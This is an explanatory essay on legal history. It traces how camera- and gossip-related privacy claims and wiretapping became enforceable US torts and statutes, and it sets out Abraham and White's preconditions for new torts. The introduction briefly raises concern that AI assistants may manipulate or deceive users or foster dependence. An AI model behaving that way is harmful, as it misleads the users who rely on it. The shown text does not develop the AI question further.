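# How new technological harms become legal rights, and what that predicts for AI manipulation

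## What does it take for a new kind of harm to become a legal wrong?

Privacy, freedom from wiretapping and control over one's own image are legal rights in the United States, and people can sue those who violate them. Each began as a complaint about a new technology, such as the portable camera or the telephone. Over decades, judges and legislatures turned these complaints, but not others, into rules that courts enforce. People now worry that AI assistants (general-purpose conversational systems such as ChatGPT and Claude) may manipulate or deceive their users or make them dependent, which raises the question of whether these harms will also become legal wrongs.

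Much of the answer lies in tort law. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. American judges made most tort law case by case, as common law, and each state has its own version.

### Why an injury is not enough

A plaintiff, the person who sues, needs a cause of action, which is a set of elements that entitles anyone who proves them to a remedy. Defamation, for example, requires a false statement, so a newspaper that humiliates someone by printing true facts has not defamed them, however badly they suffer. The humiliated person will lose unless some other cause of action covers what the newspaper did.

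Many real harms are not legal wrongs. At a 2022 discussion, UVA Law's *White Abraham Book panel*, the torts scholar Michael Green recalled the organiser joking that a dozen better speakers had already turned her down, which hurt his pride but gave him no grounds to sue. In a graver example from Simons (2024), morality may require a person to rescue a stranger from serious harm when they could do so easily, but the common law does not. New technology adds more examples. Protesters and advertisers now project messages onto buildings without the owners' consent. According to *Property and Projection*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, two courts have heard owners' claims and both found that the common law offered no relief, because light is intangible and the owners had suffered no economic loss.

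A defendant can raise the problem at the very start by filing a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes that the facts in the plaintiff's complaint are true and decides only whether some cause of action covers them. If none does, the case ends before any witness testifies. Claims about unfamiliar harms are especially vulnerable to dismissal at this stage. *Torts Without Names, New Torts, and the Future of Liability* (Abraham and White, 2019) points out that a judge who thinks the facts are one of a kind will be reluctant to let the suit go on, since a new rule would probably apply only to that case.

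### Four routes to a new right

Judges can extend the common law themselves. *New Torts* (Goudkamp, 2023) quotes an English chief justice who declared centuries ago that torts are "infinitely various, not limited or confined", along with modern remarks to the same effect. A court can act as soon as one injured person sues, and it can compensate that person for harm that has already happened. But it can decide only the dispute in front of it, and it has to justify the result from earlier decisions.

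Judges disagree about how boldly to use this power. *Dynamic Tort Law* (Sharkey, 2023) compares two cases about conversion, a tort that makes people liable for treating someone else's property as their own, even by mistake. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), researchers had turned a patient's cancer cells into a commercial cell line without his knowledge. The California Supreme Court refused to call this conversion because it feared that liability without fault would burden innocent scientists and discourage medical research, and it thought the legislature should decide. In *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), a company that registered internet addresses had unwittingly given away sex.com, which another customer had already registered. A federal appeals court, applying California law, extended conversion to cover the loss. The trial court had wanted to leave the matter to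 the legislature, but the appeals judges replied that the legislature could change the rule later and that they need not leave the area without a rule in the meantime.

Legislatures have more room than courts, because a statute can define a wrong that no court has recognised and settle who enforces it. Some statutes contain a private right of action, which lets individuals sue as well as officials. Some provide statutory damages, a fixed sum that the defendant owes for each violation without proof of how much the victim lost. This helps when a harm is real but hard to value in money. But a legislature may never act, and even when it does, a plaintiff in federal court must still have standing, which means showing a concrete injury of their own.

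A constitutional ruling can establish a right that no ordinary statute can take away, but the US Constitution mostly restrains governments, so a ruling that limits the police usually leaves a private company free to do the same thing. When the Supreme Court has applied the Constitution to private tort suits, it has often narrowed them. *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) barred public officials from winning defamation suits against the press unless the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011) the Court protected church members who had picketed near a Marine's funeral. A jury had found their conduct outrageous, but the Court called outrageousness a "highly malleable standard". A new tort that covers speech has to survive the same scrutiny.

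The last route is regulation by agencies, which act under powers a legislature gives them. An agency can investigate a company and set standards without waiting for a victim to find a lawyer and sue. But it cannot go beyond its statute, and the penalties it collects may not go to the people who were hurt. Regulation can also make it harder for them to win in court. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law on medical devices preempted, or displaced, state tort claims against a manufacturer. Where federal law allows such claims, a company may still argue that it was not negligent because it followed the regulator's rules.

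### The preconditions for a new tort

Tort theorists have mostly tried to explain the torts that exist. *What Is a Tort?* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) summarises one leading account, on which torts are rules that serve society's welfare by discouraging harmful behaviour and spreading the cost of accidents. Other theorists see torts as wrongs for which the wrongdoer owes the victim a remedy. Abraham and White complain that neither group says much about the wrongs that never became torts. Their own theory, which also covers those wrongs, consists of four preconditions.

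**Perceived wrongfulness** comes first and matters most. It has two overlapping parts, social salience and normative weight. A harm becomes socially salient when people outside the legal system start to see the conduct behind it as a wrong that someone should answer for. Mass production made the harm from defective goods salient in this way. By the mid-twentieth century, consumers were using countless products from manufacturers they had almost no connection to. People came to think it unfair that a manufacturer could profit from the sales and pay nothing for an injury merely because nobody could pinpoint its negligence. In the 1960s, courts made manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of fault.

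Normative weight depends on how blameworthy the conduct is and how much of it existing torts leave without a remedy. Data breaches show why it matters whom the public regards as the victim. When hackers steal card details from a careless shop, the banks that issued the cards have to cover the fraudulent charges. Abraham and White don't expect a new tort to help the banks. They argue that most people see the customers as the shop's victims and would say the banks could have protected themselves by contract. Sharkey doubts that blame explains how courts decide. She thinks they look for whoever could most readily have prevented the harm, and step in where neither a contract nor a regulation already deals with the risk. The two readings often lead to the same result, but on Sharkey's, a bank with no contract to protect it might have a good claim even if the public didn't see it as a victim.

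**Justiciability** means that courts can apply the new rule. Its elements must be "discrete, concrete, and contained", so that judges can foresee a core of routine cases rather than endless arguments about where liability stops. One scholar proposed a tort of suppressing protected speech, which would have required courts to weigh property and contract rights against free speech each time. Abraham and White think this kind of vagueness may be why the proposal failed. Courts must also be able to measure the damages. Spoliation of evidence, the failure to preserve something that another person needs for a lawsuit, has clear enough elements, and several states recognise it as a tort. Many other courts have been unwilling to do so because the loss is the value of a case that the plaintiff might have won, and nobody can say with confidence what that was.

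The privacy torts are hard to square with this condition, since embarrassment has no market price. Abraham and White suspect that judges worried less about the exact size of an award because courts allowed recovery only for highly offensive conduct, which made the award partly a punishment. If they are right, a plaintiff with a hard-to-measure injury does better against a defendant who behaved very badly than against one who was only careless.

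**The lack of another remedy** is the third condition, which they call essentiality. Judges feel less pressure to invent a tort when another body of law already deals with the conduct. The federal Fair Housing Act and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbid several kinds of discrimination and let successful complainants recover damages and lawyers' fees, which made new discrimination torts less likely. Failures of tort law can also lead to legislation. Congress passed the Clean Air Act partly because nuisance, the tort that protects the use and enjoyment of land, had neither deterred heavy pollution nor compensated the people who suffered from it.

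**Practicality** concerns the economics of bringing cases. Judges need a steady supply of similar lawsuits to work out the limits of a new tort. In the United States, that supply depends on lawyers who mostly work for contingent fees, a share of whatever the client wins. A case that asks for a new cause of action costs far more than a routine one, because the lawyer must argue unsettled law at trial and again on appeal, often against a company that fights harder because it expects many more such suits. The potential award has to justify that expense and the risk of losing. Abraham and White consider a possible tort for unwelcome sexualised behaviour that existing law does not reach, where many awards might not exceed $5,000. A lawyer who took a third of that would earn less than $1,700, and few would take the case for that fee alone. A lawyer who expected many similar clients might, since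 the cost of establishing the tort falls mainly on the first suit. The prospect of punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant, also encourages lawyers to sue, more so for deliberate wrongdoing than for carelessness.

The four criteria are matters of degree, and the more clearly a proposed tort meets one, the less fully it has to meet the others.

### A century without a new name

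Abraham and White wrote in 2019 that courts had not adopted a new named tort in nearly a century. The last were the privacy torts and intentional infliction of emotional distress. But their article treats the product liability of the 1960s as new in all but name, and it reports that several states recognise spoliation, which has a name. It also argues that courts have created new torts within negligence without admitting it. For example, when a court decides that landlords must take reasonable care to keep criminals out of a building, it appears to remove an old restriction but in substance creates a new liability. So courts mostly stopped creating new intentional torts with their own names, while liability kept growing in other ways.

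They expect courts to start recognizing new torts again, because more and more of the harm people suffer is intangible, such as the misuse of personal data. They expect these torts to be narrow and have specific names, rather than create a broad right against something like "invasion of data privacy". Judges tried a catch-all tort for intentional harm in the twentieth century, called "prima facie tort", and hardly ever used it. For data breaches, they predict that courts will not impose liability for the hack itself, since most victims suffer little measurable harm. But if leaks of private information become common and no strict regulation deters them, they predict that some courts will eventually hold companies liable for negligently letting confidential records become public. They expect the first successful plaintiffs to be small groups of people with unusually severe harm.

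### How judges present change

Judges who extend the law seldom say so. *Tort Law and the Construction of Change* (2022), a later book by the same two scholars, calls this habit "cloaking": judges explain a decision in the language of precedent, which hides their actual reasons. Sharkey finds a good example in the domain-name case. The appeals court had applied conversion, a tort once used to settle disputes over lost horses, to an entry in an internet registry. Yet it insisted that it had created no new duties and had only applied "settled principles of conversion law", and it cited the cancer-cell decision in support, though that decision had gone the other way. Courts can also use the language of precedent when they refuse to extend the law. In the cancer-cell case, the court first observed that no reported decision had ever imposed this kind of liability on medical research, and then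 gave its policy reasons for not being the first.

Scholars help fit new wrongs into existing law. When the emotional distress tort was new, William Prosser, who wrote an influential treatise on torts, grouped it with battery, assault and false imprisonment, which were centuries old. A court that adopted the new tort could then feel that it was doing something familiar.

In *How to Make a New Tort*, Bernstein (1997) turns the same observation into advice for creating torts that redress harms to women. She presents it as three paradoxes: to succeed, such a tort should seem not to be new, should seem to have its roots in contract rather than tort, and should not seem to be the work of feminists. Given how courts behaved in the cases above, the first paradox probably applies well beyond torts of this kind. The other two are more specific to the campaigns she had in mind, although the point about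 feminists may apply to any reform that judges associate with a political movement.

If successful new torts tend not to look new, they are hard to count. Goudkamp observes that it is often unclear whether a court has created a tort or stretched an existing one, and finds most of the reasons courts give for accepting or rejecting new torts unconvincing. This ambiguity can help plaintiffs. Priel argues in the Ottawa Law Review that Canadian courts could impose liability for harassment in several doctrinal ways without announcing a "new" tort. Priel thinks evidence that harassment is common and harmful gives courts a good reason to act, but they also need a respectable basis in existing doctrine.

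### How far the theory can predict

Abraham and White derived their preconditions from torts whose fate they already knew, which makes a good fit easier to achieve. The sliding scale makes it easier still, because when damages are hard to measure, one can explain a tort's success or failure by whether the conduct was bad enough to compensate. Nobody can measure social salience independently of the outcome. Sharkey also thinks that their work leaves out or underplays several forces, including the availability of insurance, judges' distrust of juries, and a Supreme Court that has overridden the common law more forcefully than their account of gradual adjustment suggests.

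The theory is probably most reliable for identifying obstacles. A proposal with vague elements, small damages and an existing regulator predictably has poor prospects. The theory is much less helpful when the conditions conflict. When Abraham and White applied it to sexualised misconduct after the MeToo movement, they found intense public concern and damages that a court could handle, but also small awards and a standard of liability that would be hard to define. They were uncertain what the courts would do.

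## How did unease about cameras and gossip become the privacy torts?

For most of the nineteenth century, a photographer needed the subject to sit still. Faster cameras then let strangers take pictures of people without their knowledge, while newspapers were filling columns with gossip about private lives. In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued that people should be able to sue over both. They complained that gossip had "become a trade" and argued that publicity could cause worse suffering than a bodily injury. The American privacy torts grew out of their article.

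No existing tort covered the complaint. Defamation did not apply to true gossip, and American courts did not compensate people for hurt feelings, however cruel the conduct, unless the defendant had committed some other legal wrong. Warren and Brandeis argued that judges had already been protecting privacy for decades under other names, instead of asking legislatures to create a new right.

### The right hidden in older cases

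Warren and Brandeis drew much of their evidence from cases about unpublished writing. If a man noted in his diary that he and his wife dined apart one evening, courts would stop anyone from printing the diary and, according to Warren and Brandeis, from publishing the fact itself. Copyright could not explain the protection of the fact, since it covers an author's wording but not the facts. They concluded that the courts were protecting the man's domestic life. In *Prince Albert v. Strange* (1849), a workman had kept copies of etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert made for their own amusement, and the copies reached a man who planned to exhibit them. The English court blocked both the exhibition and his catalogue, which only described the etchings.

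Other judges had relied on contract or breach of confidence. In an English case of 1888, a photographer took a woman's portrait and sold extra copies, which a stationer used as Christmas cards. The court found that he had broken an implied promise to use the negative only for her order. During argument the judge asked what would happen if someone took such a picture "on the sly", and her lawyer admitted that there would be no contract to enforce. Warren and Brandeis thought new cameras had made this gap intolerable. When a portrait required a sitting, the sitter could rely on an agreement with the photographer. Faster cameras let strangers take pictures without any agreement, and only tort law, which imposes duties on strangers, could hold them liable.

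Warren and Brandeis wrote that the principle behind all these cases was "that of an inviolate personality", and that a court applying it to photographs and gossip would not be inventing a new one. Under the limits they proposed, nobody could sue over a publication of general interest, reports of court or legislative proceedings, or facts they had made public themselves, and people could rarely sue over spoken gossip. Neither truth nor good intentions would be a defence. Warren and Brandeis admitted that no fixed formula could separate private matters from public ones, and expected courts to act only against "the more flagrant breaches of decency and propriety".

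### Roberson's defeat and the narrow statute

In 1899, California became the first state to legislate, banning the publication of almost anyone's portrait without written consent, in newspapers as well as advertisements. *Prosser's Privacy Law* (Richards and Solove, 2010) describes the statute as ineffective, and the legislature repealed it in 1915.

The decisive test came in New York, where a flour company and a box maker had printed about 25,000 copies of Abigail Roberson's portrait under the words "Flour of the Family" without asking her. The prints hung in shops, warehouses and saloons, and people who recognised her jeered. She said the shock had confined her to bed and forced her to call a doctor. She sued for $15,000 and an injunction to stop the companies from using the portrait. She could not claim defamation, because the portrait was a good one. Two lower courts allowed her suit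 to proceed, but New York's highest court rejected it by four to three.

Chief Judge Parker, writing for the majority in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co.* (1902), found that each of the English cases rested on property or a breach of trust, and none on the plaintiff's feelings. He also could not see where a right to be let alone would end. If it covered a picture, he reasoned, it would also have to cover a written description, then a spoken comment on someone's looks, and then any insult. He foresaw a vast number of suits, some "bordering upon the absurd". He showed little sympathy for the injury itself, remarking that others would have "appreciated the compliment to their beauty".

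But Parker wrote that the legislature could avoid these difficulties by forbidding the use of a person's name or picture in advertising without consent. A statute can stop at an arbitrary point, whereas he thought a court had to apply a principle to every case it covered. Judge Gray, who dissented, drew a similar line and thought a court could enforce it. He accepted that people would have to put up with strangers photographing them, and objected only when someone used the photograph for commercial gain. Both judges saw how to separate advertising from ordinary publicity, but they disagreed about who had the authority to do it.

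The decision was unpopular. *The New York Times* attacked it in an editorial, and one in the American Law Review called it a shock to "the ordinary sense of justice of mankind". Some law journals defended the majority, and others thought the majority had the law right but regretted the outcome. According to *A Historical Retrospective on New York’s Right of Publicity Law* (2018), the outcry prompted the legislature to act in 1903.

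The new statute closely followed Parker's suggestion. Its text, as the state's highest court later quoted it in *Binns v. Vitagraph Co. of America*, made it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name, portrait or picture "for advertising purposes, or for the purposes of trade" without written consent. The person could also sue for an injunction and damages. A plaintiff did not have to show that the picture was embarrassing, and a defendant who had permission could prove it with a signed paper. Plaintiffs depended heavily on the statute. In *Ellis v. Hurst*, a 1910 case, an author who objected to a publisher's use of his name on his stories conceded that he would have had no case without the statute.

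### Georgia accepts the right

An advertisement in an Atlanta newspaper showed Paolo Pavesich, an artist, beside a sickly, badly dressed man. It presented Pavesich as someone who had wisely bought life insurance and the other man as someone who had not. Pavesich had never held a policy with the insurer, whose agent had obtained the negative of his photograph from a photographer. He sued for $25,000 for libel and violation of his right of privacy. The trial judge dismissed the suit, but all the justices of the Supreme Court of Georgia voted to revive it in *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co* (1905).

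The justices agreed with Parker that no court before 1890 had expressly rested a decision on a right of privacy. Richards and Solove report that a Michigan court came close in 1881, when it held a doctor liable for bringing an untrained young man to watch a woman give birth, but it treated the wrong as deceit. But the justices reasoned that a court must leave a case to the legislature only if it is new in principle, and can itself apply an old principle to new facts. They found an old principle protecting privacy in natural law and in scattered rules, such as the Roman law against shouting until a crowd gathered around someone and the English law against eavesdropping. In their view, earlier judges had stretched property and contract law to protect privacy because they disliked announcing anything new, and the same caution had led Parker's majority to conclude that an unfamiliar right did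 not exist.

The justices dismissed the fear of endless litigation. They wrote that if the right existed, its inconvenience to the courts was irrelevant, and that without legal protection people might avenge such insults themselves. This does not really answer Parker, who complained that nobody could say where the right stopped. The facts of the case provided a better answer because they allowed a narrow ruling. The justices held only that an advertiser may not use someone's picture without consent, and that the victim need not prove a specific financial loss. They saw no conflict with free speech because such an advertisement expressed no idea or opinion. They declined to decide whether politicians could object to pictures of themselves, or whether a newspaper could print someone's likeness beside an article about them.

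So Georgia's judges and New York's legislature arrived at almost the same rule, but Georgia's was easier to extend. Plaintiffs there could argue that the same principle covered other conduct, whereas New York plaintiffs had to fit their claims to the words of the statute.

Neither rule did much about gossip. Warren and Brandeis had called the unwanted portrait "the simplest case" and cared more about the press, but most of the early suits were against advertisers. Richards and Solove think these cases resemble what lawyers would now call unfair trade practices. Having advertisers as defendants probably helped the right survive, because a judge could rule against a flour company without deciding what newspapers could print.

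Between the world wars, judges began to apply the right of privacy to personal information. In 1927 Kentucky's highest court held that a creditor had violated a Dr Morgan's privacy by putting up a sign saying that Morgan owed him $49.67. In 1931 a California court allowed a former prostitute to sue over a film about her earlier life, including her trial for murder. By 1940, fifty years after the article, courts in twelve states had accepted some right of privacy, and two more states had a privacy statute.

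### Four torts instead of one

William Prosser, whose treatise had also helped establish the emotional distress tort, sorted these cases into three groups in 1941 and added a fourth in lectures in 1953. His 1960 article *Privacy*, which drew on more than three hundred cases, presented the four groups as separate torts with little in common except their name.

Prosser worried that plaintiffs were using privacy claims to get around safeguards that defamation law had built up over centuries, such as the defence of truth. Richards and Solove read his categories as an attempt to limit the right to privacy, but the categories also made the right respectable. In 1964 New Hampshire's highest court adopted them and cited his treatise. He then printed that decision in his casebook as authority for them.

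He also drafted the privacy sections of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), a summary of the common law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it, but most courts adopted these definitions almost word for word.

| Tort | What the defendant did | What else the plaintiff must show |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion upon seclusion | Intentionally intruded, physically or otherwise, on the plaintiff's solitude or private affairs | The intrusion would be highly offensive to a reasonable person |
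| Publicity given to private life | Publicised a private matter about the plaintiff | Publicising the matter would be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and the public has no legitimate interest in it |
| False light | Publicised something that placed the plaintiff in a false light | The false light would be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and the defendant knew of the falsity or recklessly disregarded it |
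| Appropriation | Took the plaintiff's name or likeness for the defendant's own use or benefit | Nothing further |

Under the American Law Institute's official comments, intrusion requires no publication, so it includes opening someone's mail or watching an upstairs window through binoculars. "Publicity" means telling the public at large, or so many people that the matter is bound to become public, so telling one person or a small group is not enough. According to the comments, the Supreme Court had not settled whether the Constitution allows damages for publishing true private facts.

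### What "highly offensive" did

Parker had feared that a right of privacy would turn every insult into a lawsuit. The requirement that the conduct be "highly offensive to a reasonable person" removed most of these cases. The word "highly" excludes ordinary rudeness and curiosity. "Reasonable person" means that the court asks how people in general would react, so a trivial remark is not unlawful just because it badly hurt someone unusually sensitive. A judge can also end the case early if they think no reasonable person could be highly offended.

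The test let courts rely on a shared sense of when someone had gone too far, which could change with the times, without having to agree on what privacy was. *The Offensiveness Torts* (Abraham and White, 2023) argues that intrusion, disclosure and an old form of battery (offensive touching) all protect a personal space that others may not enter. If so, Prosser was wrong to think his torts had almost nothing in common.

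The first Restatement, in the 1930s, had already expressed the idea in different words, requiring an "unreasonable and serious" interference. The later wording is vaguer than most tort elements, and Prosser himself disliked tests of this kind. He complained in 1960 that by appealing to "ordinary sensibilities" or community standards, courts had taken on a power of censorship. The other elements limit that power somewhat. A plaintiff who complains of disclosure must also show wide publicity and a lack of legitimate public interest, and the claim can fail on either point however offended the jury might be.

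Appropriation works without the test because its boundary is clearer. A court only needs to ask whether the defendant used the plaintiff's identity for their own benefit without the plaintiff's consent. Appropriation later gave rise to the right of publicity, which protects the commercial value of a person's identity.

### Did Prosser freeze the law?

Richards and Solove argue that Prosser gave privacy law legitimacy but limited its ability to grow. Judges had asked whether a new injury violated the right to be let alone, but after Prosser they asked whether it fitted one of his four categories. In 2010 Richards and Solove could find no new privacy tort since his death in 1972. He had left out breach of confidence, which makes people liable for revealing what someone entrusted to them, even though Warren and Brandeis had relied on confidence cases. Edward Bloustein, a legal scholar, objected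 to the four categories in 1964, arguing that all privacy invasions were affronts to human dignity. Prosser replied that any further kinds of invasion were so far "a matter of the personal penchants of professors rather than court recognition".

The clearest gap concerns personal data. In *Shibley v. Time* (1975), an Ohio court dismissed a complaint about a magazine publisher that sold its subscriber list to advertisers, because the sale would not humiliate a person of ordinary sensibilities. In *Dwyer v. American Express* (1995), cardholders sued for appropriation after the company sold their names to merchants. An Illinois court rejected the claim because a single name had little value until the company sorted it into a list. Companies collect most data in small, innocuous pieces, so no single step looks "highly offensive" enough to pass the threshold that screens out trivial suits, even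 if the resulting dossier would alarm its subject.

The case for Prosser is that without him courts would have had little they could apply. "The right to be let alone" is so broad that a punch in the nose would violate it, and a judge instructing a jury could use a list of elements far more easily than an appeal to personality. Richards and Solove themselves describe the cases he inherited as a mess and concede that nobody can know how the law would have developed without him. The spread of the right across the states fits this defence. Fourteen states had recognised some form of it by 1940, and by 1964 Prosser could list thirty-one whose courts accepted at least one of his torts, with statutes in four more. Courts were already moving in this direction, so he does not deserve all the credit.

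Some of the blame placed on Prosser may also belong to Warren and Brandeis's original idea. Richards (2011) points out in *The Limits of Tort Privacy* that they designed their right for use against newspapers that published true, embarrassing facts, and that it protects against emotional injury. A subscriber whose name appears on a marketing list has usually suffered neither publicity nor distress. Judges less constrained by Prosser might have covered such cases, but only with a different account of the harm.

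### England and Germany

English judges never adopted the American torts, although Warren and Brandeis had based their argument largely on English cases. The judges instead developed breach of confidence, which protected people whose doctors, employees or friends revealed their secrets. It imposed no duty on strangers, a weakness Warren and Brandeis had identified in 1890. In 1990, after journalists had photographed the injured actor Gorden Kaye in his hospital bed, the Court of Appeal held that English law gave him no right of privacy.

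The Human Rights Act 1998 then required courts to respect the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The House of Lords still refused to create a general privacy tort in *Wainwright v. Home Office* (2003). A year later it ruled for the model Naomi Campbell against a newspaper that had published details of her treatment for drug addiction, with photographs taken in the street. The judges asked whether she had a reasonable expectation of privacy and weighed her privacy against freedom of expression. They no longer required a prior relationship of confidence. English courts now call this wrong misuse of private information. It covers much of what the American disclosure tort covers, but the disclosure doesn't have to be highly offensive.

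Germany began with a narrow rule about pictures and later added a broad principle. A 1907 statute generally required a person's consent before anyone could publish their picture. In 1954 the Federal Court of Justice recognised a general right of personality, based on the postwar constitution's guarantees of human dignity and free development of the personality. The case concerned a newspaper that had printed a lawyer's formal demand for a correction as if it were an ordinary reader's letter. Four years later, in a case similar to Pavesich, the same court awarded damages to an amateur horseman whose photograph had been used to advertise a sexual tonic.

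The German right is close to the "inviolate personality" that Warren and Brandeis wanted. Judges decide its limits by weighing it against other interests, especially freedom of the press, and they have gradually sorted their decisions into categories of typical cases. So even a legal system that accepts the general principle seems to need categories. German courts can add a category when a new kind of injury appears, whereas most American courts have treated Prosser's list as complete.

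### How long it took

Warren and Brandeis published their complaint in 1890, Roberson lost in 1902 and Pavesich won in 1905. The wider law was not settled until Prosser's article in 1960 or, on a stricter view, the Restatement in 1977. The rule about advertising came sooner because it had a simple test, whether the person had consented to the commercial use, and New York enacted it within about a year of Roberson's defeat. Claims about gossip and snooping had no such test, so courts made them manageable by requiring conduct that a reasonable person would find highly offensive.

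## How did wiretapping come under legal control?

A wiretap lets someone listen to a telephone call from a basement or a street, without going near either speaker. Early twentieth-century law was poorly suited to stopping this. Trespass law protected land and belongings from physical interference, but a tapper could attach a wire to the telephone company's line outside the house. Theft law didn't fit either, because the tapper took nothing away from the speakers. Most victims never found out, so few complained. Some states passed criminal statutes, including Washington, which made it a misdemeanour in 1909 to intercept a telegraph or telephone message. Federal agents had broken that statute in the first wiretapping case to reach the Supreme Court.

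### Olmstead and the trespass test

During Prohibition, Roy Olmstead ran a smuggling business in Seattle that employed at least fifty people and sold more than $2 million of liquor a year. Over nearly five months, federal agents tapped eight telephones and filled 775 typed pages with notes of what they heard. They placed the taps in the basement of an office building and in the streets near the defendants' houses, without trespassing on the defendants' property. Olmstead and others argued that the agents had violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches and seizures by the government.

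In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the government by five votes to four. "There was no searching. There was no seizure", wrote Chief Justice Taft, because the agents had not entered a house and had used only their hearing. He thought the Fourth Amendment covered material things, such as a sealed letter in the mail, which was a paper in the government's care. But someone who installed a telephone "intends to project his voice to those quite outside". The Washington statute did not help the defendants either, because it did not make the evidence inadmissible. Taft added that Congress could make such evidence inadmissible. Chief Judge Parker had made a similar suggestion to New York's legislature when he rejected Abigail Roberson's claim.

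Justice Louis Brandeis, who had written *The Right to Privacy* with Samuel Warren 38 years earlier, dissented. He argued that the Amendment named houses and papers because breaking in was then the only known way to get at a person's secrets. The Court had already looked past the literal words, for example when it treated an order to hand over a document as a search. He also thought tapping a phone was worse than opening a letter, because it exposed everyone who called the number, whatever they talked about. He expected science to go further, and predicted that the government might one day reproduce papers in court without removing them from the drawer. He wrote that the Constitution protected Americans from such intrusions by giving them "the right to be let alone".

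Justice Brandeis also argued, more narrowly, that the agents had committed a crime under Washington state law and that a court should not let the government benefit from it. Justice Holmes was unsure about the constitutional argument but agreed with this one, and called the wiretapping "dirty business".

Taft's test was easy to apply, because a judge only had to ask whether officers had physically intruded. But physical intrusion was the wrong thing to test for, because the callers objected to strangers hearing them, regardless of where the wire was attached.

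### A neighbour's tap in Kentucky

Olmstead's case concerned only wiretapping by the government. Three years later a Kentucky man, C. H. Rhodes, sued seven people over a tap on his home telephone. He alleged that they had run about 250 feet of wire from his line to a neighbour's house and hired a stenographer to take down his family's calls. He asked for $5,000 for humiliation and mental anguish. The trial judge dismissed the case.

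In *Rhodes v. Graham* (1931), the Kentucky Court of Appeals revived Rhodes's lawsuit against neighbours who had tapped his telephone line. Rhodes had argued partly that they trespassed on equipment he rented from the telephone company, but the judges relied on the right of privacy, which they had already recognised in cases such as the one about Dr Morgan's unpaid debt. They held that a victim could recover for mental anguish alone, even though it couldn't be measured in money. They compared tapping to eavesdropping, an old common-law crime, and quoted Warren and Brandeis. To support the claim against the neighbours, they also repeated part of Brandeis's *Olmstead* dissent almost word for word, without citing it. The same argument had recently failed against the government.

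Prosser named this wrong "intrusion upon seclusion" in 1960. Courts in Georgia, Louisiana and West Virginia had reached similar results by then, and the Ohio Court of Appeals relied on all of them in the 1960s when it described an unauthorised tap as an intrusion that would offend a reasonable person. But the common law did not reliably protect people from eavesdropping. *Tort-Invasion of Right to Privacy*, a law review note, discusses a 1953 Ohio case in which a telephone company had listened to a customer's calls because it suspected her of using a private line for business. She lost because she had suffered no damage and the company had kept what it heard secret.

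### A ban that few people enforced

Congress passed the Communications Act in 1934, mainly to regulate the telephone and radio industries. Section 605 provided that "no person" could "intercept any communication and divulge" its contents without the sender's permission. The government argued that Congress had not meant to hinder federal detectives. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Supreme Court ruled that "no person" included federal agents and that testifying about a call counted as divulging it. The defendants were alcohol smugglers, and according to *Boards & Bureaus*, a report in Time, an investigator had put excerpts from 72 of their calls into the record. Prosecutors retried the smugglers and won again. In the second *Nardone v. United States* (1939), the Court extended the ban to evidence that agents found by following up on what they heard on a tap.

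These rulings limited what prosecutors could use in court more than what agents could do. *Supreme Court Limits Wiretapping*, by Today in Civil Liberties History, reports that in May 1940 President Roosevelt told the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, that the rulings did not apply to national security. The Justice Department came to rely on the word "and" in section 605, which it read to mean that agents who intercepted a call broke no law if they told nobody outside the government.

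State police had even less to fear, because the Supreme Court decided in 1952 that state courts could admit wiretap evidence. In 1963, police in Orlando, Florida, had the telephone company connect a house near a gambling suspect's home to his shared line. They rigged the equipment so that callers would not hear the click of another receiver. The Court threw out the resulting convictions in *Lee v. Florida* (1968) and overruled its 1952 decision. The Court had found no prosecutions of law enforcement officers under section 605 in 34 years, and only three of private individuals.

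Enforcement had depended on prosecutors, who had little reason to charge the police officers they worked with. Excluding wiretap evidence helped defendants, but did nothing for people whose calls the police had tapped but who were never charged. Section 605 did not expressly allow those people to sue.

### Berger, Katz and the reasonable expectation of privacy

The Supreme Court changed the constitutional rule in two cases in 1967. In *Berger v. New York*, the Court struck down a state law that let judges authorise eavesdropping for two months at a time without specifying which conversations the police were after. It ruled that the law gave officers too much discretion. In effect, the Court also told legislatures what a valid law would need to contain.

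In *Katz v. United States*, FBI agents had attached a recording device to the outside of a public telephone booth that a gambler used to place bets. They had not entered the booth, so under the *Olmstead* test they had made no search. The Court ruled that a search no longer required physical entry, writing that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". The agents had been careful to record only the gambler's own calls, but they had not asked a judge for a warrant.

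Justice Harlan, in a separate opinion, supplied the test that later courts adopted. It has two parts:

- the person must have shown an actual expectation of privacy;
- society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable.

Katz met the first part of the test by shutting the door of the booth. He met the second because people generally assume that nobody outside can hear a call made from a closed booth, even if passers-by can see the caller. Someone who shouts into a telephone on a crowded pavement would fail the test.

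Like Prosser's "highly offensive" test, Harlan's test relies on shared standards, and courts can stretch it to cover new technology. But if people get used to surveillance, they stop expecting privacy, and the protection may shrink when they need it most.

### How the Wiretap Act made the harm enforceable

Congress passed the Wiretap Act in June 1968 as part of a larger crime bill. The act allowed the police to tap telephones, but only to investigate listed crimes and with a judge's order, and it made tapping a crime for almost everyone else. To get an order, the police had to show probable cause and explain why ordinary methods would not work. An order normally lasted no more than thirty days.

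Section 605 had tied interception to disclosure, but the Act also made intercepting a call illegal in itself. Disclosing or using the contents was a further violation. A plaintiff therefore did not have to prove that the listener had repeated anything or that the tap had caused a loss. Telephone companies kept some freedom to monitor their own lines, so the Ohio customer might still have lost her case, but the company could not have won just by showing that it had not disclosed what it heard.

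Victims could sue for the greatest of their actual losses, $100 for each day of the violation, or $1,000. They could also win punitive damages and have the defendant pay their lawyer. These provisions dealt with two of the obstacles that Abraham and White describe. A court did not have to put a price on the loss of privacy, and a lawyer could afford to take a case in which the client had lost no money. The Act also partly addressed secrecy. A judge who had authorised a police tap generally had to notify the people named in the order within ninety days of its end, but victims of illegal taps still had to discover them by luck.

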